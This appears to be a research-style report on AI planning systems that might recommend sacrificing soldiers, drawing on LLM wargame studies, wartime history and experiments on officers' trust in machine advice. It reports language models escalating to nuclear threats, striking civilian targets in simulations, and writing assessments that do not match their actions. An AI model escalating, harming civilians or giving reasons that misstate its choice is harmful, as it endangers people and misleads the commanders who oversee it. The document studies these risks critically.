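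Their first point matters less to a commander deciding whether to follow a model's advice than to historians of nuclear crises, because she wants data about the model. Their second point is more troubling for her, because it implies that a model's advice may reflect what people have chosen to write about. If writers cover rearguards that saved an army more often than those that died for nothing, a language model could overestimate how often such stands succeed, though none of these studies tested for that.

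Payne proposes that training on human ratings of a model's answers explains GPT-5.2's restraint, and that the pressure of a deadline can overcome it. Panda and Reddie mistakenly credit Payne with the hypothesis that such training makes a model more likely to escalate.

Payne summarises a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues that gave the same US–China crisis to language models and to national security experts. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, reacted strongly to how the scenario was framed, and did not account for differences between opponents. Those models are now old, but ignoring differences between opponents would be a serious weakness in a planner, since whether a rearguard can hold depends largely on who is attacking it.

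### Harm to civilians

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) presents a benchmark of how language models treat people on the other side of a conflict. It reports 90 simulated air conflicts, 30 each with Meta's LLaMA-3.1, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini-2.5. In each simulation, one model controlled six fictional nations for 14 turns. Each nation took up to three actions a turn from a list of 30, which included diplomacy and strikes on military, civilian and dual-use targets. Dual-use targets, such as railways and power plants, serve both soldiers and civilians.

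| Average result | LLaMA-3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes on civilian targets per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Simulations with at least one such strike | 67% | About a third | 17% |
| Strikes on dual-use targets per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |

Strikes on civilian targets were rare relative to the 252 actions that six nations could take in a simulation. But every such strike is illegal, and the available targets included hospitals and refugee camps. The only statistically reliable difference between models in strikes on civilian targets was between LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5.

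Drinkall also gave each civilian and dual-use target an expected number of civilian deaths, based on past attacks. A bridge counted as 5, a railway station as 30, a refugee camp as 86 and a residential area as 221. The strikes chosen by LLaMA-3.1 averaged 28.4 expected deaths, compared with 17.6 for Gemini-2.5. Across all three models, the average rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five, which suggests that a planner consulted repeatedly during a long campaign might recommend increasingly harmful strikes.

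An average of this kind can mislead because it can fall while the total rises. A model that strikes one bridge, one railway station and one refugee camp has a total of 121 and an average of about 40. If it strikes two more bridges, the total rises to 131 but the average falls to about 26. A commander comparing planners should also ask for the total.

The benchmark has other limits. Half of the available actions were military strikes, which may have encouraged violence, and Drinkall had no human players to compare with the models. The benchmark also doesn't measure a nation's own casualties, so a model could score well by protecting enemy civilians even if it wasted its own soldiers' lives, or score badly even if it kept its soldiers safe.

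### Programs that win and programs that write

AlphaZero's sacrifices were based on millions of finished games, but a language model can recommend a sacrifice without any such record. It might write that holding the bridge raises the chance of success to 70%, but that figure need not be based on any count of successes. COA-GPT outscored programs that had trained on the battle it planned, without having trained on it itself, so this kind of planning can work well. But its success in one scenario is much weaker evidence than AlphaZero's results.

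Unlike AlphaZero, which outputs only moves and numbers, a language model can give reasons in plain language, and a staff could check some of them. But those reasons may not explain the choice. Payne had the models write their assessments before choosing an action, and the action sometimes did not match the assessment. Claude wrote that it might be "under-weighing the risks of continued escalation" and in the same turn threatened the enemy's cities. GPT-5.2 repeatedly wrote that its restraint was failing but continued it. Payne acknowledges that nobody can directly observe how the reasoning leads to the decision.

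The two kinds of program are likely to go wrong in different ways. A program trained only to win ignores any loss that its designers did not penalize in training. A language model has been trained on a great deal of text about the value of soldiers' lives, but the wording of a request may change how much weight it gives those lives. If other models behave like GPT-5.2, a commander who tells one that she must win by Friday could receive a much bloodier plan than if she left out the deadline.

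Developers can combine the two approaches by having a language model draft plans and a simulator test them. Drinkall describes a Pentagon project called Thunderforge that aims to do this with automated wargaming. Such a system would base its estimates on simulated results, which is better than a language model writing down a number, but the estimates would still depend on how the simulator models the enemy.

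### The enemy in the simulation

The enemy units in the COA-GPT test moved to fixed positions, guarded the river crossings and fired at whatever came within range. A rearguard or a feint cannot deceive an enemy that behaves this way. Goecks and Waytowich list a more realistic opponent as future work. The nations in Drinkall's simulation all ran on the same model, and Payne's players faced other language models or copies of themselves.

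Payne's games also show how suddenly a good forecast can fail. Claude predicted its opponents' actions most accurately of the three models, with an average error of 85 points on the ladder. In one 12-turn game, it was winning easily on turn 11 and treated GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as weakness. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. GPT-5.2's past behaviour had been fairly predictive until it faced certain defeat. An army that has just trapped a rearguard, or been trapped by one, may change its behaviour just as abruptly.

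Running more simulations does not solve this problem. *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026) reports a senior official's prediction that AI will transform military wargames, so commanders may soon receive estimates based on thousands of runs. Suppose a planner simulates the defence of the bridge 1,000 times and succeeds in 700. The margin of error from chance alone is about three percentage points either way, and with 10,000 runs it shrinks to about one. That looks precise enough to show that the system's plan in the earlier example saves lives on balance, which it does if its true chance of success is above about 66%.

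But suppose every run assumes that the enemy will attack across the bridge. If there is a one-in-four chance that it will cross somewhere else, and the plan works only half the time when it does, the plan's true chance of success is 65%. The expected deaths are then 315, compared with 310 under the staff's plan, so sacrificing the company increases deaths on average. Running the simulation another 10,000 times would not reveal the mistake, because the simulated enemy always crosses at the bridge.

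## Evidence from history: sacrifices ordered by human commanders

Long before machines could recommend sacrifices, commanders ordered them against real enemies, who could act differently than expected. Some commanders left papers that show what they knew, what they told their soldiers and what they hoped to gain.

### Calais, May 1940

In May 1940, German tanks reached the English Channel and trapped the British Expeditionary Force (BEF), Britain's army in France, against the coast. The BEF's best way home was through Dunkirk. At the nearby port of Calais, Brigadier Claude Nicholson commanded about 4,000 men, some of them French. *Defence of the Channel Ports*, a chapter of L. F. Ellis's British official history, sets out what London told him over two days.

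| When | Instruction | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Early on 24 May | Evacuation agreed "in principle"; fighting troops to leave last | None recorded |
| Just before midnight, 24 May | No evacuation; fight on from the best position | "for sake of allied solidarity" |
| About 2 p.m., 25 May | Defend Calais to the utmost | It symbolises co-operation with France |
| Shortly before midnight, 25 May | Continue to fight | Every hour helps the BEF |

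According to HistoryNet, the first message stopped unloading at the docks once word of an evacuation spread, and a ship left with half of one battalion's vehicles still on board. The second message came after the French commander in the north had forbidden any evacuation. The British had just left Boulogne by sea without warning the French general who was defending it alongside them, which may help explain why London cared so much about solidarity. In the same message, London told Nicholson that the harbour no longer mattered to the BEF and that a British division was marching to help him, although nobody had ordered that division to Calais.

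Winston Churchill, who had been prime minister for two weeks, thought that evacuating Calais would free the Germans there to attack Dunkirk. He also complained that "allied solidarity" was a poor reason to give men who were to fight to the end, and drafted a message that began with the German armour they were tying down. The version of the message in the official history mentions only France. Churchill, the war secretary Anthony Eden and the head of the army made the final decision not to evacuate after dinner on 25 May, and Churchill recorded that he felt physically sick afterwards. That night's telegram at last gave Nicholson the military reason for holding Calais. History of War's *Siege of Calais, 23-26 May 1940* notes that he may never have received it. The Germans intercepted the telegram and copied it into a war diary.

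By then, battalions that had landed with about 750 men were down to about 250. The Germans took the town on 26 May and captured about 3,500 British soldiers. Nicholson died in captivity in 1943.

### Whether Calais helped Dunkirk

Churchill later claimed that the three days gained at Calais had saved the army. Heinz Guderian, the German general whose corps took the town, replied that the defence was heroic but made no difference. Both men had reputations to protect. Defence-in-Depth's *The Dunkirk evacuation and the German halt order* (2016) warns that surviving German generals were happy to shift responsibility for Dunkirk onto Hitler, who was dead, and that the British writer Basil Liddell Hart believed them too readily.

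The German command halted its tanks short of Dunkirk on 24 May and did not release them until 26 May, so tying some of them down on those two days may have gained little. Ellis still credits the garrisons of Boulogne and Calais with holding two of Guderian's three armoured divisions during the most critical days, while British troops moved west to guard the route to Dunkirk. HistoryNet quotes a German division's diary for 23 May, the day before the halt, which records that Calais was strongly held and a surprise attack was out of the question.

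But the fighting on 23 May came before London had ruled out evacuating Calais, so the army would have benefited from it even if ships had later taken the garrison home. The sacrifice itself gained only the time after the garrison could have left, a day or two at most. History of War makes the best case that this time mattered: if the garrison had sailed on the night of 25 May, at least one more German division would have been free when the tanks resumed their advance after the halt, while the defences west of Dunkirk were still weak. The Allied leaders did not know about the German halt, so they could not have relied on it.

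Boulogne partly supports this argument. Most of its British defenders left on the night of 23 May, the town fell on 25 May, and by the next morning the Germans had brought guns from there to shell Calais. Churchill had feared that much the same would happen to Dunkirk if he gave up Calais.

The dispute is very hard to settle because so many men were at stake at Dunkirk that even a small increase in their chance of escape could have justified the losses at Calais. Suppose that ships could have saved all 4,000 men at Calais, and count a captured soldier as lost. More than 300,000 troops escaped from Dunkirk, so holding Calais was worthwhile if it raised their chance of escape by as little as 1.3 percentage points. Churchill could not have known how many would escape. When the evacuation began, planners hoped to rescue about 45,000 men, and on that estimate holding Calais had to raise the chance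 by about 9 points to be worthwhile. Historians have no way to measure a difference of one point, or probably even nine, in the chance of something that happened only once.

### Coventry, November 1940

German bombers devastated the English city of Coventry on the night of 14 November 1940. The evidence is heavily against the popular story that Churchill knew the target in advance and let the city burn because a warning would have shown the Germans that Britain was reading their coded messages. If it were true, it would be a very clear case of a leader sacrificing his own civilians for a later advantage.

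*Myth* (McIver, 2002) traces the story to three books from the 1970s that contradict one another. F. W. Winterbotham, a former Royal Air Force officer writing from memory, claimed he had telephoned the news to Downing Street at three that afternoon. Anthony Cave Brown wrote that Churchill had known for two days. In William Stevenson's version, a spymaster brought Churchill the news and advised him to do nothing to save the city.

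The Air Ministry's files show confusion instead. On 11 November it decoded a message about a raid called "Moonlight Sonata" on four targets. Analysts thought the targets were in the south of England, particularly London. A second message the next day named Coventry, Birmingham and Wolverhampton, but nobody connected it with the first.

On the afternoon of the raid, Churchill set off for the country, read the signals in his car and turned back to London, where he waited on a roof for bombers that never came. John Colville, one of his private secretaries, later wrote that "no dilemma arose". Colville was loyal to Churchill, and McIver's article appeared in a Churchill society's journal, but nobody compiled the Air Ministry's files to protect Churchill's reputation. Langworth adds in *Churchill & the Bombing of Coventry* that fighters went to defend the city once the target was known, but they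 were too few and arrived too late. The British also tried to jam the German signals, and the local history site Historic Coventry points out that this did not put the secret at risk.

Churchill did not know Coventry was the target, so he did not sacrifice it. The story that he did has survived, and The Week's *History detective* reports that people at the top of the intelligence establishment have repeated it. It presumably also appears many times in the training data of language models, so an AI planner that looks for precedents could rely on one that never happened.

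### Bakhmut, 2023

By early March 2023, Russian forces held ground on three sides of Bakhmut, a small city in eastern Ukraine that they had been attacking since the previous summer. President Volodymyr Zelensky decided to keep defending it, and his office said his senior generals agreed. The Russians finished capturing the city in May. Ukraine did not publish its losses. Yevgeny Prigozhin, whose Wagner Group mercenaries led the assault, said 20,000 of his fighters had died, about half of them recruited from prisons.

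Zelensky argued that the fall of Bakhmut would give Russia an open road to the larger cities of Kramatorsk and Sloviansk. Supporters of the defence added that Russia was losing more soldiers than Ukraine, with at least five Russians killed for every Ukrainian by one NATO estimate, and that holding the city gave Ukraine time to train new brigades for a summer offensive.

Lloyd Austin, the US defense secretary, considered Bakhmut more important as a symbol than as a military position. Other critics objected that the casualty ratio compared different kinds of soldiers, since Ukraine was losing experienced troops and Russia was losing many convicts with little training. The American analyst Michael Kofman thought the defence had achieved a great deal but had reached diminishing returns.

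Later events fit both sides of the argument. Russia did not reach Kramatorsk or Sloviansk that year, either because the fighting at Bakhmut had exhausted the attackers or because the city had never been the gateway that Zelensky described. Ukraine's summer offensive fell far short of its aims. The losses at Bakhmut may have contributed, but so did deep minefields and a shortage of air power.

The decision also had to be made repeatedly. Holding the city could have been right in December and wrong in March, after the Russians had threatened the supply roads. A government finds it hard to abandon a place where thousands of its soldiers have already died. Those deaths would not affect the evaluation of a program that, like AlphaZero, considers only the current position, which is a reason to consult one.

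### Counting the enemy dead in Vietnam

Casualty ratios have misled armies before. In Vietnam, where control of territory revealed little about who was winning, the US military came to measure progress by the number of enemy dead. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) connects this with Defense Secretary Robert McNamara, who had brought quantitative management methods from Ford.

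Units distorted this "body count" by exaggerating the enemy's losses and playing down their own to please their superiors. Even an honest count would have shown little about how long the Viet Cong, the communist guerrillas, were willing to keep fighting. Gallitelli cites a study by General Douglas Kinnard in which only 2% of American commanders considered the body count an effective measure of success. The reporting continued despite their doubts, so experienced officers may not correct a bad measure even when they recognise that it is bad.

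False reports of this kind would also distort a planning program's advice. Suppose a unit loses 10 soldiers and kills 10 enemies but reports killing 20. A program trained on such reports would estimate that these operations kill two enemies for every soldier lost, when the true rate is one for one. It would then recommend sacrifices based on the inflated rate.

Gallitelli retells an apocryphal story about Pentagon officials who, in 1967, fed everything they could count into a computer and asked when the United States would win. After the weekend they found a card with the answer "You won in 1965."

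### Two orders that made no sense

A commander who receives a baffling plan from a machine is in much the same position as an officer who receives one from a general. In April 1863, during the American Civil War, Ulysses S. Grant planned to march deep into Confederate territory without a secure supply line and attack the river fortress of Vicksburg from the rear. His subordinate William T. Sherman, who had proposed a different route, told his brother in a letter that he had less confidence in this plan than in any similar undertaking of the war, but that it was his duty to "co-operate with zeal" (Civil War Notebook, 2012). Three days later he wrote to his wife that the plan "must fail, and the fault will be on us all of course" (*Sherman's “Demon Spirit”*, Emerging Civil War, 2021), but Vicksburg fell in July.

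Grant risked his whole army at Vicksburg, but his plan did not require him to sacrifice any part of it. The case is still useful as evidence about trust. *Alien Oracles* (Hill and Blair, 2025), which uses it to introduce a proposal for checking AI systems against one another, observes that Sherman knew and trusted Grant. Sherman also had evidence of Grant's planning. In a memoir excerpted by House Divided, an online archive, he recalled that Grant had specified even the amount of food and tools to be carried in handwritten notes, so an officer worried about supplies could see that Grant had thought about them.

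The British cavalry at Balaclava, in the Crimea, also knew who commanded them, but this did not prevent heavy losses. In October 1854, Lord Raglan saw from a ridge that Russian troops were preparing to remove some captured guns, and he ordered the cavalry to advance and stop them. *The Charge of the Silicon Brigade* (Getto, 2026) explains that the officers in the valley could see only one set of guns, a heavily defended battery about a mile away. The Light Brigade charged it with 670 men, and within twenty minutes 278 of them were dead or wounded. This was a blunder rather than a sacrifice, because nobody had decided to give up the brigade.

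Getto expects a machine's recommendation to cause a similar disaster one day, because the people who carry it out will have a different picture of the battlefield from the one it was based on. The comparison is only partly fair, since Raglan's order was vague, whereas software can specify an exact location, as COA-GPT did for each unit. Making sure that everyone is working from the same facts is harder. A planning system may rely on data that the staff have never seen, and the staff may know about a washed-out road that is missing from the system's data.

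### What the human orders supplied

In each of these cases, people knew who had made the decision. Historians can criticise Churchill and Eden by name, and Zelensky had to defend his choice in public during the battle. Sherman expected to share the blame for a plan he had opposed. In some countries, soldiers' families can sue their government. A program cannot be shamed or punished, so only the people who built it, bought it or followed its advice can be held to account.

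Human commanders could also give reasons, though not always good ones. London gave Nicholson three in about 24 hours, and Ellis suggests that readers may doubt the value of the first, solidarity with France. Because that reason was in writing, Churchill could read it, object to it and ask for a better one. If a system gives only a probability, such as a 70% chance of success, the staff have no stated reason to challenge.

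Outsiders can also use the surviving records to check a leader's account. The records show that ministers spoke about Calais differently among themselves than they did to Nicholson, and that Churchill did not knowingly sacrifice Coventry. Software might keep better records than people, since it could save all the data it received, every option it ranked and the time of each recommendation. At Calais, by contrast, the War Office and two other authorities sent contradictory orders within 48 hours. But even a perfect log might not show why the system preferred one plan to another.

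### The plan nobody carried out

Famous cases can't show how often sacrifices succeed, because the sacrifices people remember are a biased sample. Sebag-Montefiore, in *Dunkirk*, argues that the evacuation would have failed without the battalions that stood in the Germans' path from 27 May, under orders to fight to the last man. He calls these soldiers forgotten, because earlier books gave most of the credit to the navy and the small boats. If rearguards that helped save an army can be forgotten, those that died for nothing are even more likely to be. The Light Brigade is an exception, perhaps because Tennyson wrote a poem about it.

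Even a complete list would not include the results of the plans that commanders rejected. Boulogne and Calais allow a rough comparison, since the same German corps attacked both ports in the same week and the British evacuated only Boulogne. But the two battles affected each other, because the Germans brought guns from Boulogne to Calais, and nobody can know what would have happened if the Calais garrison had sailed too.

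In the bridge example, a researcher would need about 160 campaigns fought under each plan in similar conditions to tell a 70% chance of success from a 55% chance by results alone, using the usual statistical standards. No army has fought that many campaigns similar enough to compare.

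## Evidence from experiments: when military personnel follow a machine's advice

Researchers can put the same decision to hundreds of people and change only the advice, which is impossible in a real campaign. Recent experiments on cadets, soldiers and senior officers mostly found them warier of machines than much of the writing on automation bias assumes. The main exception was a planning exercise in which a member of one team defended a machine's plan after the team had found a serious flaw in it. No participant in these studies had to decide whether to sacrifice their own soldiers.

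### Cadets identifying aircraft

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public. The cadets took part in May 2025. The public's answers came from an experiment on 9,000 adults in nine countries, which Horowitz and Kahn ran in 2022 and published in 2024. To match the cadets, the new study used only respondents from that experiment who were 25 or under and had been to university.

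Participants had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. They practised on five aircraft, then identified ten more with a time limit of seven or ten seconds. After most answers, they received advice that the researchers attributed to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and they could keep or change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether participants read that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" for the task or was still being tested and trained.

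The main comparison covers the easier rounds in which the advice came from an algorithm. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the algorithm's advice in 3.9% of these rounds, and the public did so in 9.0%. These percentages include rounds in which the algorithm was right and nobody could make this mistake. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, based on a statistical model that adjusts for differences such as age and practice scores.

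However, the cadets were better at the task to begin with. During practice, they identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52%, barely better than chance. Someone who is guessing has good reason to accept advice from almost anyone. Practice scores did not predict who followed wrong advice, but each score was based on only five aircraft, so it is a rough measure of skill.

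Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of rounds and the public in 45.1%, and conclude that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias. Their figures for aversion are probably much too high, because only about half of the rounds had correct advice, and cadets would have had to reject nearly 90% of it. The study counted advice as rejected whenever participants kept their original answer, so the count seems to include people who had already identified the aircraft correctly. The measure is therefore poor evidence that officers refuse help they need, and Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's own answer.

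The paper's overall switching rates are unclear too. Its summary tables show that cadets changed their answer in 14% of the rounds with advice and the public in 23%, but the text gives 6.5% and 11.6% without explaining the difference. By either measure, cadets switched a little over half as often as the public. Switching less often would by itself lower the cadets' rate of automation bias, since a person who ignores all advice also ignores the bad advice.

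The cadets' response to testing is better evidence of judgement. They switched in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser had been extensively tested and in 4.6% when it had not. Whether the adviser was a machine or a human made little difference. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. In this experiment, though, the researchers randomised accuracy separately, so the well-tested adviser was no more accurate than the other one, and the cadets who trusted it more were relying on its description. A commander who hears that a planning system has passed extensive tests is in much the same position, and the tests may not have included an enemy like the one she faces.

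Kahn and colleagues suspect that West Point's training explains the cadets' lower rate of automation bias, but say they can't prove it. The earlier study by Horowitz and Kahn found that people who know a little about AI rely on it too much, while people who know more are more careful. Among the participants compared here, however, knowledge of AI did not predict who followed wrong advice, which counts against the idea that lessons about AI protected the cadets. General military training might explain their lower rate, or the difference might arise because AI became much more familiar in the three years between the two surveys.

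In the harder rounds, the researchers completely hid one of the three features, so participants could not check the advice by looking at the aircraft. Kahn and colleagues therefore left these rounds out of their analysis of automation bias. These rounds most resemble the position of a commander who has an unexplained plan and cannot check it.

### Israeli personnel approving strikes

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, used a much closer match to real military software. Yahli Shereshevsky, a specialist in the law of armed conflict, built a replica of an AI target-selection system with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. They used it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, as reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially where a strike would cause heavy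 collateral damage.

In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) describes a study in which participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from an AI system. More detailed information closed the gap. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, which Shereshevsky thinks legal scholars have assumed too readily. He warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

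The word "aversion" could mislead here, because researchers can't simply mark a decision to approve a strike that may kill civilians as right or wrong. Participants may have been unfairly suspicious of the machine or too trusting of human analysts. The experiments show that people held the machine to a stricter standard than human analysts, and that stricter standard might be the right one.

If the same pattern applied to a commander's own troops, she would resist the machine most when it recommended a sacrifice. But an officer who turns down a strike can usually ask for more information and look at the target again, while the commander in the bridge example lowers the campaign's chance of success by refusing to leave the company behind. If the system's estimates are right, her refusal leads to 25 more deaths on average. She may find those deaths easier to live with, and others may find them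 easier to forgive. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the results are the same.

The finding about detailed information suggests that people might judge a system's advice more fairly if the system showed its evidence. A planning system could show its estimate of every unit's position, but it would be harder to show the basis for a prediction that a company will hold for 36 hours. People may also accept a poor explanation. Kahn and colleagues point to research in which simplistic or mentally demanding explanations made misplaced trust more likely, particularly among people who knew little about AI.

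### Labels that made no detectable difference

In 2024, 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy played the part of a gunner protecting a patrol with a remotely controlled weapon. *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, describes the experiment. Each cadet watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds, in which an unknown person came into view carrying a weapon, a camera or a phone. The cadet could shoot by clicking a mouse or let the clip run to the end, and the rules allowed shooting only after positive identification of hostile intent. The researchers added labels to some clips, like those that image-recognition software attaches to objects, and made some labels correct and others false.

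Neither kind of label made a statistically significant difference to how often the cadets chose correctly. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, the fuller report on the project by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, explains that the first 54 cadets saw clear footage. The researchers thought the labels might have been redundant because the weapons were so easy to see, so they darkened and blurred the clips for the other 27. Correct decisions fell from 77.6% to 69.4%, but the labels still had no detectable effect.

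With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a real effect. In the blurred clips, the researchers' model estimates that a cadet facing a uniformed person with a rifle would choose correctly 70% of the time without a label, 87% with a false label and 90% with a correct one. The difference between having a label and having none is large but not statistically significant. Oddly, even false labels seemed to help. The difference may be due to chance, or any label may have drawn the cadets' attention to the object in the person's hands.

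The cadets needed help with some of these decisions. In the clear clips with a false label, by the model's estimate, they chose correctly 94% of the time when a uniformed person carried a rifle but only 32% of the time when the person carried a camera of an unusual shape. They would therefore have shot the person with the camera about two-thirds of the time.

Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the cadets tended to hesitate before firing. They report that 96% of decisions on the clear footage were correct when the cadets should have held fire, against 69% when they should have shot. The 96% is inconsistent with the 32%, because half the clips that called for holding fire showed the camera. The figures make sense if they instead mean that 96% of the cadets' decisions to hold fire were correct and 69% of their decisions to shoot were. On that reading, the cadets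 were too quick to shoot, and a correct label on the camera could have prevented many of their mistakes.

Dobos and colleagues offer two main explanations for why the labels had so little influence. The briefing had warned the cadets that labels could be wrong, so they may have ignored them all. People also tend to trust what they can see for themselves. A commander considering the plan for the bridge, however, can't see whether the company will hold out until tomorrow night.

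### What makes senior officers trust a system

Cadets are many years from commanding large forces, but Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, studied officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, from whose ranks the country draws its generals and admirals. The study, from October 2023, was a conjoint experiment, a method that Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues trace to marketing. Each participant rates several invented products whose features are set independently at random, so the researcher can estimate how much each feature matters by comparing average ratings. In Lushenko's study, systems with maximum precision had an average trust score of 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.59 for those with moderate precision, so the effect of precision was 0.11.

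Each officer rated nine descriptions of an AI technology that the US Army had adopted in a large war against an equal opponent. The descriptions covered nine features, including what the technology was for, how many civilians died and how many soldiers it saved. These were among the larger effects:

| Change in the description | Change in trust |
|---|---|
| Civilian deaths rise from 0–2 to the highest level | −0.31 |
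| Precision rises from moderate to maximum | +0.11 |
| International regulation replaces no regulation | +0.09 |
| Full autonomy replaces partial human control | −0.09 |
| Contribution to the mission rises from medium to high | +0.05 |

Trust also depended on the number of soldiers saved, with a threshold at about 200, roughly the size of an infantry company. One officer accepted civilian casualties from a system "if it saves at least as many US soldiers". This counts one civilian as equal to one soldier, which is the kind of value trade-off a planning program needs. Another officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is", which is close to a definition of algorithm aversion.

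Lushenko presents the results as evidence about strategic decisions, and argues that officers probably apply similar standards at every level of war. However, the technologies in the descriptions carried out strikes, gathered intelligence, relayed communications or protected troops, and none of them recommended a plan. The officers also read how many people had died and been saved, whereas a commander has to decide from a forecast. They risked nothing by rating their trust, either. Lushenko partly recognises this, noting that the survey did not reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a real crisis.

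The survey's biggest gap on sacrifices is that it counted the soldiers the technology saved but not those lost by using it. On that scale, the system's plan for the bridge would appear as saving 25 soldiers, and the officers would not learn that it did so by sacrificing a company. Some of them might have trusted the system much less if they had known.

### A team that defended a flawed plan

Only two of the exercises covered here involved advice about a whole plan or policy. In *AI Command and Staff*, Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) describe a wargame set in the Pacific and held at the US Army War College on 18 July 2025. A team of staff officers could use Donovan, a system that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network. Because of earlier exercises, the organisers discouraged its use at the start. The team asked Donovan for a solution as soon as the rules allowed.

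The machine's plan looked valid but did not account for resource limits. The team built on it and noticed the problem about thirty minutes into the game. Even then, one member replied, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf blame anchoring, the tendency to stay close to whatever idea comes first, and say the team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

The evidence is anecdotal, as Wilcox and Metcalf acknowledge. No other team received the same flawed plan from a human planner, so the trouble may have come from being given any ready-made plan rather than from trusting a machine. But the episode shows how advice on a plan differs from advice on an aircraft. Trained officers needed half an hour to find a basic error, and by then they had put work into the plan and had less time to replace it.

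In the other exercise, on 1 July 2025, Army strategists in training had to propose an American response to a Chinese cyber-attack. They settled on a policy far less aggressive than the machine's first recommendation, so they were willing to overrule it. But neither they nor the machine mentioned Taiwan, which the lead facilitator thought they should have considered.

Kahn and colleagues would call this an error of omission, in which people overlook something because the machine did not prompt them. Their experiment, however, could only measure errors made by following advice. The students might well have forgotten Taiwan without any software, since the facilitator had noticed the same gap in other student proposals. In the bridge example, an error of omission would be spending the available time arguing over the two plans without ever asking whether engineers could blow up the bridge so that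 everyone could withdraw.

Wilcox and Metcalf conclude from GPT-4o's omission of one topic that generative AI cannot reason about situations without precedent. The topic appeared in neither the scenario nor the students' papers, so its omission by one model is weak evidence for such a broad claim. GPT-4o is also far behind current models.

### Why the results differ

These studies differ in too many ways for anyone to be certain which difference matters most. The most likely explanation for much of the variation is how easily people could check the advice. The Australian cadets could watch the person in the clip, and they ignored the labels. The American cadets could compare the aircraft with a guide, and few of them followed wrong advice. The wargame team had no quick way to test a whole plan, and they built on it. If this is right, the low rates of automation bias in the simpler tasks give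 little reason to expect low rates in a headquarters, where checking takes hours.

Higher stakes seem to make people less willing to rely on a machine. The Israeli participants became more reluctant to rely on the system as expected civilian harm rose, whereas the wargame team risked only losing a game. But people can still judge badly when the stakes are high. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. By Kahn and colleagues' account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, and the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

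In these studies, greater time pressure did not go with greater reliance on the machine. Participants who had seconds to look at an aircraft or a clip mostly kept to their own view, while the wargame team had much longer and still relied on the machine. But none of the studies combined a complicated plan with a very short deadline. Press reports from Gaza described operators approving targets within seconds. If accurate, these reports suggest that wartime practice can differ greatly from an experiment.

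What people know about a system's reliability also affects whether they follow its advice. The Australian cadets had heard that the labels could be wrong, and the American cadets gave more weight to an adviser that had been extensively tested. Long experience with a system may influence people more than any briefing. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied.

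This is a particular danger with sacrifices, which a planning system would rarely recommend. Suppose the system has been right for two months about fuel, routes and the time it takes to move a brigade, and the staff have reasonably stopped checking its work. Then it recommends leaving a company at a bridge. The commander trusts the system because of its record on matters such as fuel, but that record is very weak evidence about how long the company can hold.

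### Orders to one's own soldiers

None of these experiments asked people to act on a machine's advice to send their own soldiers to probable death, and the results support opposite guesses about what they would do. Commanders might reject such advice even more firmly than the Israeli participants rejected strikes, because the people at risk are in their care. Wilcox and Metcalf argue that good commanders have an emotional bond with their troops that no software can reproduce. A commander with such a bond may refuse to consider a plan that treats a company as expendable.

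But the same bond could make a machine's advice attractive. Dobos and colleagues describe "moral buffering", in which people protect themselves from guilt by sharing the burden of a decision with a machine. An officer who could hardly bear to choose which company stays behind might be relieved to have a system choose. Her relief would help if the sacrifice was necessary and she would otherwise have delayed it until too late, but it would do harm if only her reluctance would have made her look for another plan.

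Researchers could test this with methods they already use, by giving officers the two plans for the bridge with identical figures and telling half that the recommendation to leave the company came from the staff and half that it came from a decision-support system. Other versions could add an explanation, cut the time to decide to two minutes, or show officers beforehand how accurate the system's forecasts had been. To find out whether officers follow the system when they should, and not just how often they follow it, researchers would also need a simulated campaign in which its estimates were sometimes badly wrong.

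If half the officers accepted the sacrifice when the staff recommended it and 40% accepted it when the system did, researchers would need about 385 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. The simplest version of the experiment, with two groups, would need about 770 people, well under half the number who took part in the Israeli experiments.

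## Evidence from systems in use: what human approval has amounted to

Armed forces already use decision-support systems in combat, mostly to choose targets rather than plan campaigns. Officials usually insist that a person approves every strike, so the use of these systems offers some evidence of what that person does in practice. The evidence is patchy because much of it comes from anonymous officials and the Pentagon has not published its most important inquiry.

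### Maven and the first day of the Iran war

The US military has its own version of the Maven Smart System, which NATO has also adopted. The system combines data from many sources, uses image recognition to find possible targets and helps staff list sites to attack. Kahn and colleagues report that 20 people in an American corps used it to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

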